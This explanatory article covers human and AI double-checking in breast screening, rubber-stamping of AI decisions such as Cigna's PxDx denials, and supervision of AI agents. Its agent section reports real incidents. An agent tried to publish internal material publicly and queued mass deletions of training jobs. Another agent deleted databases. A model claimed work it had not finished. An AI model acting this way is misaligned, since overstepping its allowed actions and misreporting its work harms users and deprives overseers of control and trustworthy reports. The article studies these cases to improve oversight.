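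Blinding can't remove shared causes of error such as tiredness. Both readers usually go through a batch of about 40 women's mammograms in the same order, so if their attention flagged towards the end, they would tend to miss cancers in the same women. The randomised trial CO-OPS tested this with 360 readers and almost 1.2 million women by reversing the order for the second reader in half of the batches. NIHR, the British public body that funded the trial, reports that screening found cancer in 0.88% of women with the reversed order and 0.87% with the usual one. Individual readers detected no fewer cancers as they went through a batch, and they called fewer women back for further tests towards the end. Tiredness within a batch therefore doesn't explain why readers miss the same cancers.

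CO-OPS also supplied the data for the English studies of double reading, blinding and agreement between readers. Their figures come from overlapping groups of women in 2012–2014, so they don't independently confirm one another.

### When one of the readers is an AI

An AI could make a good second reader if it misses different cancers from the first. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) found some sign of this in a set of 95 cancers. Fifteen were missed by at least one of five radiologists, including four that appeared only as a subtle asymmetry or a patch of denser tissue. The AI missed eight, none of that type. These numbers are small, but other studies cited in the paper also found that people and AI tend to miss different kinds of cancer.

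Warren and colleagues tested replacing the second reader with an AI while people still arbitrated. They used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and paired the first reader's original decision with that of an AI made by Google, where several of the researchers work. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases from the human–AI and all-human arrangements.

The human–AI arrangement detected 49.2% of cancers and the all-human one 48.0%. This met the study's preset standard for non-inferiority, which allowed the AI arrangement's detection rate to be up to five percentage points lower. A loss of five points would have been serious, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.7 to +3.2 points, so a loss near that size is unlikely. False alarm rates were similar. Replacing the second reader with AI would have cut total reading time by an estimated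 36% at one centre and 44% at the other, even though more cases went to arbitration.

The overall result hides what arbitration did to the AI's early detections.

| When the cancer was found | Two humans: flagged | Two humans: recalled after arbitration | Human and AI: flagged | Human and AI: recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At that screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Before the next screening | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
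| At the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

The 100% is true by definition, since the original screening found those cancers only because a reader had flagged them. Before arbitration, the human–AI pair had flagged about a third of the cancers that would otherwise have surfaced months or years later, at least twice as many as the two humans. The arbitration panels rejected about three-quarters of those the pair had flagged.

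In all, panels overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and the next screening found 52. The AI had not always located the cancer. It marks suspicious areas with boxes, and in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had recorded the cancer's position, its boxes were in the wrong place. In another 20, it marked both the cancer and healthy tissue. The panels could also compare many of the mammograms with earlier ones, which the AI doesn't analyse, and an area that has looked the same for years is less worrying.

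Of the 2,400 women the AI flagged but the panels decided not to recall, 2,307 did not have cancer, so the panels were right to overrule the AI about 96% of the time. Accepting the AI's verdict in all 2,400 cases would have meant about 25 false alarms for each cancer, compared with about four among the women whom the human–AI arrangement did recall. Panels with better information about which AI flags to trust could catch some of the 93 cancers they dismissed, but simply telling panels to defer to the AI would mean recalling the other 2,307 women too.

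The AI's benefit looks much larger when measured before arbitration. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, calculated that replacing one reader with the AI would raise cancer detection before arbitration from about 8.6 to 10.2 per 1,000 women. In Warren's study, after real people had arbitrated, the figures were 7.6 without the AI and 7.8 with it, not a significant difference. The studies covered different sets of centres, but the contrast is a good reason to measure the whole procedure instead of inferring its performance from its parts.

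A service can also keep both human readers and add AI as an extra one. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI in live use flagged 1,345 mammograms for another review. Senior readers recalled 55 of the women, and 11 of them had cancer, which is about one extra cancer for every 122 extra reviews. The readers dismissed most of the flags quickly, often after looking at earlier mammograms.

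### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence comes from a randomized trial in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues compared standard double reading with a procedure in which an AI scored each mammogram's risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the AI group, one radiologist read most mammograms and two read those with the highest scores. According to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), the trial included 105,915 women. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, a statistically significant difference.

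Interval cancers were less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI might have reduced interval cancers by about a third or increased them by almost a fifth. The trial established that the AI procedure wasn't meaningfully worse, but it didn't establish that the procedure prevented interval cancers.

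The two results are consistent. The detection rates work out to about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.0 without. Because the groups were assigned at random, about the same number of women in each should have had cancer. Yet the AI group had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 and only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have surfaced after the follow-up ended, or never. Some women will have gained from earlier treatment, but the higher detection rate alone doesn't show how many.

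Two radiologists still read the mammograms with the highest risk scores, and at least one read each of the rest, so the trial isn't evidence that a second reader is unnecessary. It does suggest that a service can safely use a good risk score to decide which mammograms get a second reader, provided the service has tested the score as thoroughly as the trial did.

### When the AI's suggestion is wrong

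In these studies, most of the AI's answers were correct. Other experiments have looked separately at how radiologists respond to its mistakes. An early example is *Automation bias in mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023). According to a summary by de Vries and colleagues, a wrong AI opinion could sway breast-screening radiologists at every level of experience, especially the least experienced.

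Chen and colleagues used eye-tracking cameras in a pilot study published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers examined 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. There were only 14 such cases, so the typical reader missed four or five more cancers than when reading alone.

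The cameras recorded much smaller changes. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47, and stayed on each for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences seem too small to account for such a large drop in detection. The readers may have looked at many of these cancers and then decided they were harmless because the AI hadn't marked them. If so, making readers look longer wouldn't help much.

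When the AI marked healthy tissue, the readers correctly cleared 39% of the women, up from 21% when they read alone. Every reader saw the cases without AI first, so practice or a stricter attitude in the second session might explain part of this improvement, and perhaps part of the fall in detection too.

Sossavi and colleagues also found that readers were sceptical of the AI's marks. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women and could see the marks of a first reader, which was either a radiologist or an AI. When the first reader was wrong, the second reader's odds of making the right decision were about twice as high if the mistake was the AI's, mainly because second readers rejected its false alarms. Telling them who the first reader was raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. But they also rejected 13 correct marks on cancers, all made by the AI.

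Both experiments suggest that radiologists question what an AI marks but too readily trust what it leaves unmarked. In Sossavi's study, second readers detected 88% of cancers overall, but when the first reader had missed a cancer, they found it in only 20 of 52 readings. Part of that gap arises because readers tend to miss the same cancers. Cancers were far more common in both experiments than in screening, which may have made the readers more alert, so neither gives a reliable rate for everyday work.

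### What carries over to text and code

The calculation for shared misses applies to any pair of checkers. In the batch of 1,000 AI-drafted reports with 50 serious errors, a first checker who catches 70% leaves 15. A second who also catches 70% would leave four or five if their misses were unrelated, but about ten if the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0.5. The screening data can't tell us the value of ρ for reports, but they make zero implausible, so a manager who plans for only four or five remaining errors is probably underestimating.

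An organisation can lower ρ by giving the second checker different information. One person might compare the report with the file while the other telephones the client. An AI can also lower ρ if it misses different things than the first checker, as it seems to in mammography. This is less likely when the AI checks text written by a similar model. In Song's test, two reviews by the same model found fewer planted errors than reviews by two different models.

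Two checkers of a long document can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. Even in mammography, where a reader makes one decision about one woman, the AI sometimes flagged the right woman because of the wrong spot. A report contains dozens of statements. If one checker rejects it because of a date and the other because of an income figure, each has missed an error the other found. Checkers should therefore record the exact statement they object to, and the organisation should compare those records instead of the verdicts.

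Arbitration may work better for facts in a document than for mammograms, because a third person can settle a factual dispute from the evidence but can only add another opinion on a matter of judgment.

Most offices lack the follow-up that screening services have. Those services eventually find out about many of the cancers that their readers missed and the correct alarms that their panels dismissed. An error in a benefit report may never be noticed. Complaints give a distorted count of these errors, because a client who receives too little has more reason to appeal than one who receives too much. Software faults are somewhat easier to find when they crash a program, since people notice the crash and engineers can trace it to the change that caused it. But a security flaw can remain in the code for years until somebody exploits it. Without follow-up, an office can still keep a list of the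 objections that its arbitrators dismissed and have somebody recheck a random sample of them against new evidence.

The finding that readers don't tire within a batch is probably the least transferable to other work. In the live AI study, an opinion on a mammogram took 59 seconds on average, so a batch of 40 would take about 40 minutes. Readers in the English programme must also examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, after extensive training. That doesn't automatically qualify them to arbitrate, which the British *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* treats as a separate skill learned through experience and continuous feedback on decisions. A caseworker or programmer who settles disagreements between checkers but never hears which decisions were wrong can't improve in the same way.

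## How does professional review become rubber-stamping?

The radiologists in these studies missed cancers in mammograms they had looked at, but a professional can also approve an AI's output without looking at it. Rubber-stamping is approval without an examination that could have changed the decision. It often depends more on how an organisation arranges the work than on how the reviewer thinks.

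### Misled or absent

Suppose Carla and David each approve an AI-drafted benefit report that overstates a client's income. Carla compared the report with the file, noticed a pay slip that didn't fit, and assumed the AI had a good reason for ignoring it. David clicked "approve" without opening the file. The client receives too little money in both cases, but the remedies differ. Carla might have caught the error if she had worked out the income before reading the draft. Teaching David about automation bias would help little, because he approved the report without assessing it.

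Many reviewers read only some of the items they sign. Their overall detection rate is the share of items they examine multiplied by the share of errors they catch in those items. A reviewer who examines 20% of 1,000 reports and catches 70% of the errors in the ones examined has an overall detection rate of 14%. If 50 of the 1,000 reports contain a serious error, this reviewer will correct about seven and approve the other 43 uncorrected, while the log shows that a qualified person approved all 1,000.

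Some reviewers look at AI output without taking much in. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about "glazed-eyed" workers who overlook mistakes because the AI is right most of the time.

A reviewer can also examine one part of a document and rubber-stamp another. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on review capacity, cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 by two computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. Someone who looks for an invented source will usually discover that it doesn't exist, so probably no reviewer looked. They may still have studied the papers' arguments closely, and the conferences may never have asked them to check references.

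### 72 seconds per item

A reviewer who must approve 400 items in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, assuming no breaks, meetings or questions from colleagues. If only six of those hours are spent reviewing, the time per item drops to 54 seconds.

Whether 72 seconds is enough depends on the item. Radiologists in the live AI study took 59 seconds on average to give an opinion on a mammogram. A benefit report with a long file takes longer. In the earlier example from Lijo's model, six minutes of checking finds 70% of errors, and by the same formula 72 seconds finds about 21%. Spending six minutes on each of the 400 items would take 40 hours.

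Under this quota, a conscientious reviewer may do the most good by spending six minutes on each of 80 items and signing the other 320 unread. On the same assumptions, which ignore the time it takes to open a file and find the right page, this finds only 14% of the errors, fewer than a quick look at everything. If opening the file and finding the page takes a minute, a 72-second review of every item leaves 12 seconds each for checking and finds about 4% of the errors. A six-minute review leaves five minutes, so reading 80 items finds about 13% of all the errors.

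A reviewer who reads 80 of 400 items, chosen at random, and records that nobody read the other 320 has done an honest spot-check. The review becomes rubber-stamping when all 400 items go out with the same signature.

Naito's general condition for real review is that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Hiring helps only for a while if the workload keeps growing. At 30% growth a year, a rate Naito assumed for illustration, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by 2.6 years. The argument applies mainly where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices and journals. A hospital has more control over how many cases its staff must read.

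Patent offices provide some evidence that review gets worse when reviewers have less time. Naito cites research on examiners who got fewer hours for each application when they were promoted. They then searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If examiners had to clear these applications in the time they usually take for a month's intake, they would have about 37% of the usual time for each. But the office could let the queue grow instead, so the surge isn't evidence that examination has become less thorough.

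### Why an overloaded reviewer approves

Letting the queue grow is often the more honest choice, but it can hurt the reviewer. Managers notice a late item the same day, but they may never learn of a wrong approval. Suppose 20 of the 400 items contain errors, and one in 20 missed errors eventually leads to a complaint traced to the reviewer. A reviewer who signs everything unread can expect one complaint. A reviewer who spends 40 hours and catches 70% of the errors can expect 0.3. The second reviewer has spared 14 clients from an error, but has fallen four days behind to avoid 0.7 of a complaint.

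Refusing can also be risky. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that people may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Other reviewers have no power to refuse. In 2020, the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

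A reviewer also needs access to the evidence behind a decision. If an error shows up only in a record they can't open, extra time won't help them find it.

### Cigna's PxDx system

Several of these causes appear together in the best-documented case. In March 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on how the American health insurer Cigna denied claims using a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), which is much simpler than a language model. Cigna listed the illnesses for which it would pay for each test or treatment, and a computer picked out claims that didn't match the list. Cigna's medical directors, who are doctors, then signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records, according to former employees. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters.

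Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that period, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace. Each month, medical directors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

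Cigna designed this process without a detailed review, so overwork doesn't explain the lack of one. An ordinary denial went through a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. PxDx removed most of that cost. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the development of PxDx, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna was entitled to refuse, and said that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors.

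Muney could be right about most of the claims. The time spent on a denial doesn't show whether it was correct, and a good list could produce mostly correct denials with no doctor involved. One patient, himself a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an independent reviewer read the medical record and overturned it seven months after the test. We can't establish an error rate from one case, and appeals in general are a poor guide because few people make them. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

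Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. After patients sued, the company added that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*). In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and rejected the allegation about 1.2-second reviews. It admitted that it used PxDx to decide whether some services were medically necessary, and that it denied claims for some of two plaintiffs' tests after a PxDx review.

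### What the courts have decided

The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) deals with health plans that promised a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that PxDx met this requirement because its doctors approved or denied the claims. The judge ruled that the plans' wording didn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that Cigna broke a California law that allows only a doctor or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

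At this stage, the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. He also dismissed much of the case, including all of the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits. Three plaintiffs lost their remaining claims too, because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx hadn't handled their cases and they offered no evidence against it.

In August 2026, when the two sides filed their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), no court had yet ruled on what Cigna's doctors did. Both sides were still questioning witnesses, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The plaintiffs proposed October 2026 as the date for asking the court to let them represent other patients. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. In Minnesota, a lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict algorithm has survived a major challenge, according to *No, the UnitedHealth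 AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026).

### Detecting rubber-stamping

Review times can rule out a real examination but can't prove that one took place. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. An average of 72 seconds is harder to interpret, because it could come from 400 quick looks or from 80 careful reviews and 320 instant approvals. The individual times would show which, as would a log of the source documents the reviewer opened, but a file may stay open for six minutes without the reviewer reading it.

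Managers also look at the override rate, the share of the AI's outputs that reviewers change or reject. It follows the same formula as the flag rate in a spot-check, so very different situations can again produce the same rate.

| | AI's error rate (q) | Errors caught (d) | Sound items wrongly changed (f) | Override rate | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, careful reviewer | 2% | 95% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
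| Poor AI, reviewer who reads one item in ten | 20% | 10% | 0% | 2% | 18% |

Checking whether the overrides were correct doesn't distinguish the careful reviewer from the mostly absent one either. The careful reviewer's overrides are right about 95% of the time, and the other's are always right. The two reviewers differ in the items they approved.

A study by researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital system in New York, illustrates the problem. It covered 32,501 scans for pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lungs. An AI flagged suspected clots, and radiologists made the diagnosis. Respiratory Therapy reports that the AI and the radiologists agreed on 97.8% of the scans. Expert radiologists reviewed the remaining 715 or so and sided with the original radiologist in 88.7% of them.

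The radiologists were still reviewing the scans, despite the low override rate. They found 483 clots that the AI had missed, or 15% of all confirmed cases. Most scans show no clot, so an AI can miss many clots and still be right on 98% of scans.

The study is less reassuring about what the radiologists missed. They reportedly detected 99.2% of clots, but the experts reviewed only scans on which the radiologist and the AI disagreed, so nobody looked for clots that both had missed. DOTmed reports that when only the AI had flagged a clot, the experts sided with the radiologist 85.6% of the time. The published percentages imply that the AI alone flagged about 177 scans and was right about roughly 25 of them. Those 25 are 0.8% of about 3,200 confirmed clots, which accounts for the entire gap between 99.2% and 100%. The 99.2% figure therefore seems to be accurate only if the AI and the radiologist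 never missed the same clot.

To find clots that both had missed, experts would have to do a blind re-examination of a random sample of the roughly 29,000 scans that both had called clear. If the experts found no clots in 300 of these scans, up to 1% of the 29,000 could still contain one, and the true detection rate could be as low as 91%. If they found none in 3,000, the rate could be no lower than about 98%, assuming that the experts missed nothing.

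It is also not settled that experts side with the radiologists in nearly nine in ten disagreements. An earlier analysis, presented at a 2024 conference, had almost the same disagreement rate but found the radiologists right in only 77% of disagreements, according to AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*.

Changes in the override rate are just as ambiguous. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who read over 100,000 scans for the same condition as a hospital system introduced an AI. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or stopped questioning them. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, which could have encouraged shortcuts, but diagnostic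 speed stayed about the same.

Comparing individual reviewers can reveal more than their average does. Some radiologists in that study rejected half of the AI's positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them. If they were reading similar scans, at least one group was making many mistakes. To find out which, a hospital could recheck a sample of each radiologist's approvals or plant errors for them to catch. Some of these errors should be obvious, such as a report about the wrong patient, because anyone who approves one almost certainly didn't look.

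### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that weak review can do more harm than no review. He examined 41 policies that require human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. The policies can then legitimise flawed systems. When critics object that an algorithm makes serious mistakes, a government agency can answer that an official has the final say, and adopt the algorithm without fixing it. If the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can shift the blame to the official.

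A reviewer with a d of 14% catches seven of the 50 errors in 1,000 reports, which is better than catching none but leaves clients with 43. Clients would be better off if the agency had no reviewer to point to and therefore insisted on an AI with an error rate of 2%, which would make 20 errors. Green's argument is strongest where the promise of review persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise have rejected, but it is hard to measure how often that happens.

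The lung-scan study is a good reason not to extend his conclusion to all review. The radiologists caught at least 483 clots that the AI missed. They had the original images, the training to interpret them and the authority to overrule the AI. Cigna's medical directors reportedly had the authority and the training but not the records. To fix their review, Cigna would have to give them the records, enough time to read them, and a scorecard that counted wrong denials as well as speed.

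An organisation that won't pay for this could automate the decision openly. According to ProPublica, Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, automatically block payment for wrongly coded claims but don't reject claims on medical grounds this way. EDPS recommends presuming that a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation would then have to show that the system's error rate is acceptable without relying on anyone to catch its mistakes. A low rate may not be enough if the number of decisions grows. Naito points out that halving the error rate while tripling the number of decisions produces 50% more errors.

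Naito would instead limit how much work enters review, for example by making people who submit a lot wait longer. This protects the reviewers' time but delays people with legitimate claims or applications, and Naito presents it only as a stopgap.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then obtain democratic approval before adopting the algorithm. People who favour repairing review could accept most of this. They are more likely to disagree with him about systems already in use. Switching off the algorithm may bring back slow or inconsistent human decisions, but keeping it exposes clients to its errors while the agency finds out whether its reviewers catch them.

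## What does supervising the process add to checking the result?

Someone who checks only a finished report can't undo anything the AI did while producing it. This matters little when the AI only drafts text, but organisations increasingly use AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and can search databases, run programs and send messages along the way. Suppose a benefits agency lets an agent gather the evidence for its reports. To confirm a client's address, the agent writes to her former partner, from whom she is hiding. Even a perfect checker would approve the finished report, which may be correct in every line, and could not take back the letter.

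A report can also be right for a bad reason. An agent might recommend 20 hours of home care, the correct figure, because it copied last year's report without assessing the client again. A checker who finds support for 20 hours in the file will approve this too. Copying will do harm when the client's needs have changed. Sometimes the agent breaks a rule while producing the report, for example by reading medical records it had no permission to open.

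### Where a person can step in

Before the work starts, a supervisor can design the procedure by deciding what the agent can reach and which tests its work must pass. An agent that can't send letters won't disclose an address in one, even if its supervisor is inattentive later. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, discusses a database incident in which the live data and the backups were both within reach, and points out that a warning in the agent's instructions doesn't reduce its ability to do damage. But designing the procedure protects only against dangers somebody thought of.

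A supervisor can also require approval before the agent takes particular steps, which suits actions that nobody can reverse. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes examples from Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. In one, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. In another, it attempted a mass shutdown and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. An automated check stopped both, but a person asked for approval could have done the same.

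Approval works only if a refusal blocks the step and the approver can foresee the consequences. Jarmak contrasts a gate that blocks the step with an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the agent remains free to go ahead. A request to delete a folder of temporary files looks harmless to an approver who doesn't know that a colleague keeps the only copy of a client's letters there.

Watching the agent while it works can reveal patterns that no single step shows, such as an agent opening 300 client files for a task that needs three. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among what monitoring can detect. But a watcher has to react in time, and an agent can delete a folder in less than a second, so watching works better against slow drift than sudden damage.

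Reading the record afterwards can show that the letter went out or that the agent copied the 20 hours, but can't prevent either. The record can also help find other faulty reports. If the agent used an expired table of benefit rates one day, a reviewer can use the log to find every report written with that table, whereas a checker who finds the wrong rate in one report may correct only that one.

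The best record of an agent's work is a log of actions that the surrounding system writes, because the agent's own account can be wrong. In tests that Jarmak describes, one model submitted its work in every trial but had solved only 44% of the tasks, as measured by an external test. The reasoning that models write out as they work is also becoming less dependable, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

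### How small errors add up

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error 82% of the time (0.99^20). Over 100 steps, the figure falls to 37%. If a supervisor repairs 70% of errors as they occur, the error rate per step drops from 1% to 0.3%, and the agent completes 20 steps correctly 94% of the time. With q as the error rate per step, d as the supervisor's detection rate and n as the number of steps:

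share of tasks without an error = (1 − q(1 − d))^n

The formula assumes that steps fail independently, that any error makes the task fail, and that the agent never corrects itself. Agents often correct themselves, for instance when a program they wrote fails to run, so 82% may be too low.

A person who checks only the final result, and repairs 70% of faulty results, achieves the same rise from 82% to 94% as one who checks every step, with one check instead of 20. The rise alone is therefore not a strong argument for checking every step.

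| 20 steps, each 99% reliable | Tasks that end correctly |
|---|---|
| No check | 81.8% |
| Every step checked, d = 70% | 94.2% |
| Result checked once, d = 70% | 94.5% |
| Every step checked, half of the errors invisible when they occur | 87.8% |
| Every step checked, d = 70%, f = 1% | 77.1% |
| Result checked once, d = 70%, f = 1% | 93.7% |

Checking each step therefore needs another justification. It may raise d, because a single step is short and its evidence is readily available. It may also prevent harm before the task ends, or stop the agent from building 15 more steps on a mistake in the fifth.

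False corrections do more damage when the supervisor has more chances to make them. With a false correction rate of 1%, checking all 20 steps gives a worse result than not checking at all. In this example, checking every step helps only if the rate is below about 0.7%.

The 94% also depends on errors being visible when they occur. Suppose the agent records a client as living alone, and the supervisor approves the step because nothing in the file so far contradicts it. Twelve steps later, a tenancy agreement turns up with a second name on it. If half of all errors are like this, and the supervisor still catches 70% of the visible ones, d is only 35% and the success rate is about 88%. Someone who checks the finished report against the complete file could catch such an error, so supervising the steps doesn't make a final check redundant.

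### Step-by-step feedback in training

"Process supervision" usually has a different meaning in machine learning, where it refers to giving a model feedback on each step of its reasoning during training. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), by Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, compared this with feedback on final answers alone. On school maths problems, the two kinds of feedback produced similar numbers of correct answers, but the reasoning differed. Among solutions with a correct answer, feedback on steps, or a learned imitation of it, reduced the share with a faulty step to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier results.

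*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, found that supervising the process improved final answers too. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to harder maths problems, and the researchers used those labels to train a model to score solutions. They generated 1,860 solutions to each test problem and had the scoring model choose one. It chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a scoring model trained only on final answers.

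Later work has made step-by-step feedback look less essential for getting right answers. DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, largely by rewarding correct final answers. Its researchers said their own attempts to score steps had failed, because it was hard to define a step or tell whether one was correct, and because a model in training learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes. But rewarding answers doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba reported in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) that models often reach correct answers through flawed steps.

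Training feedback can lower the error rate of everything a model later produces, but it doesn't mean that anyone supervised a particular output. Even if a vendor paid people to grade hundreds of thousands of steps during training, an agency that uses the model can't tell a client that anyone watched the steps behind her report.

### People who watch reliable machines

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the main difficulty with watching an automated process. A company automates a job because the machine does it better than a person, and then asks a person to make sure the machine is doing it well. That person gets less practice at the job and so becomes worse at judging it. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display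 where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, she noted, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The coding agent Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Users approve 97% of these requests, but most commands are safe, so this figure alone, like any override rate, doesn't show how carefully users check.

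Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which assesses each command without asking the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

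The automated check also stopped almost all the dangerous commands that testers refused. It let 116 through, and testers refused six of those. At their average rate of 13.6%, they would have refused about 16. Adding a tester after the automated check would raise the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. If a supervisor approved every step of the 20-step task and caught ordinary errors at the same 13.6% rate, the task's success rate would rise from 82% to 84%.

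Real users may do better than this because, unlike the testers, they risk losing their own work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in persuading people to use the automated check, and its article doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment. Anthropic's data from real work also suggest that the automated check is safer, but this evidence is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen which mode to work in, and an AI model graded the harm, so something other than the approval method could explain part of the gap.

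People behave quite differently when Claude Code shows them a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Many of these rejections probably reflect a change of mind or a different preference, so 39% isn't the rate at which they catch errors, but people have to look at a plan to object to it. Reviewing a plan also takes one decision about the direction of the work, whereas a person may face fifty permission requests in an afternoon. An organisation with limited attention should probably focus it on plans and the few irreversible steps. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

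Many users no longer approve individual steps. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. The Decoder reports that in a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, this rises to more than 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, but experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for beginners. Experienced users seem to be watching the agent instead of approving each step, though these figures don't measure how many errors they catch.

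Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, made a similar case against repeated approvals in June 2026. He told The Register that people who are repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions will do a good job at first, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". In *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, Hembree (2026) reports that Brandwine compared them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. Brandwine gave no measurements, and Hembree points out that Amazon sells agents and would benefit if customers stopped checking every action. Still, the decline Brandwine describes matches the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment.

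Amazon's alternative relies mostly on narrow permissions, automated limits and a log of what each agent did and for whom. Brandwine also described agents that fixate on one destructive approach, such as deleting a database and recreating it when asked for an upgrade. He said explaining to the agent why this would cause an outage worked much better than simply forbidding it.

### One engineer and 64 agents

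A large software project from May 2026 shows what a supervisor can achieve mainly through design and tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner moved Bun, his widely used program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. He did this in 11 days with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.) The change added about a million lines. Reading them at one line per second without a break would have taken nearly 12 days, longer than the rewrite took.

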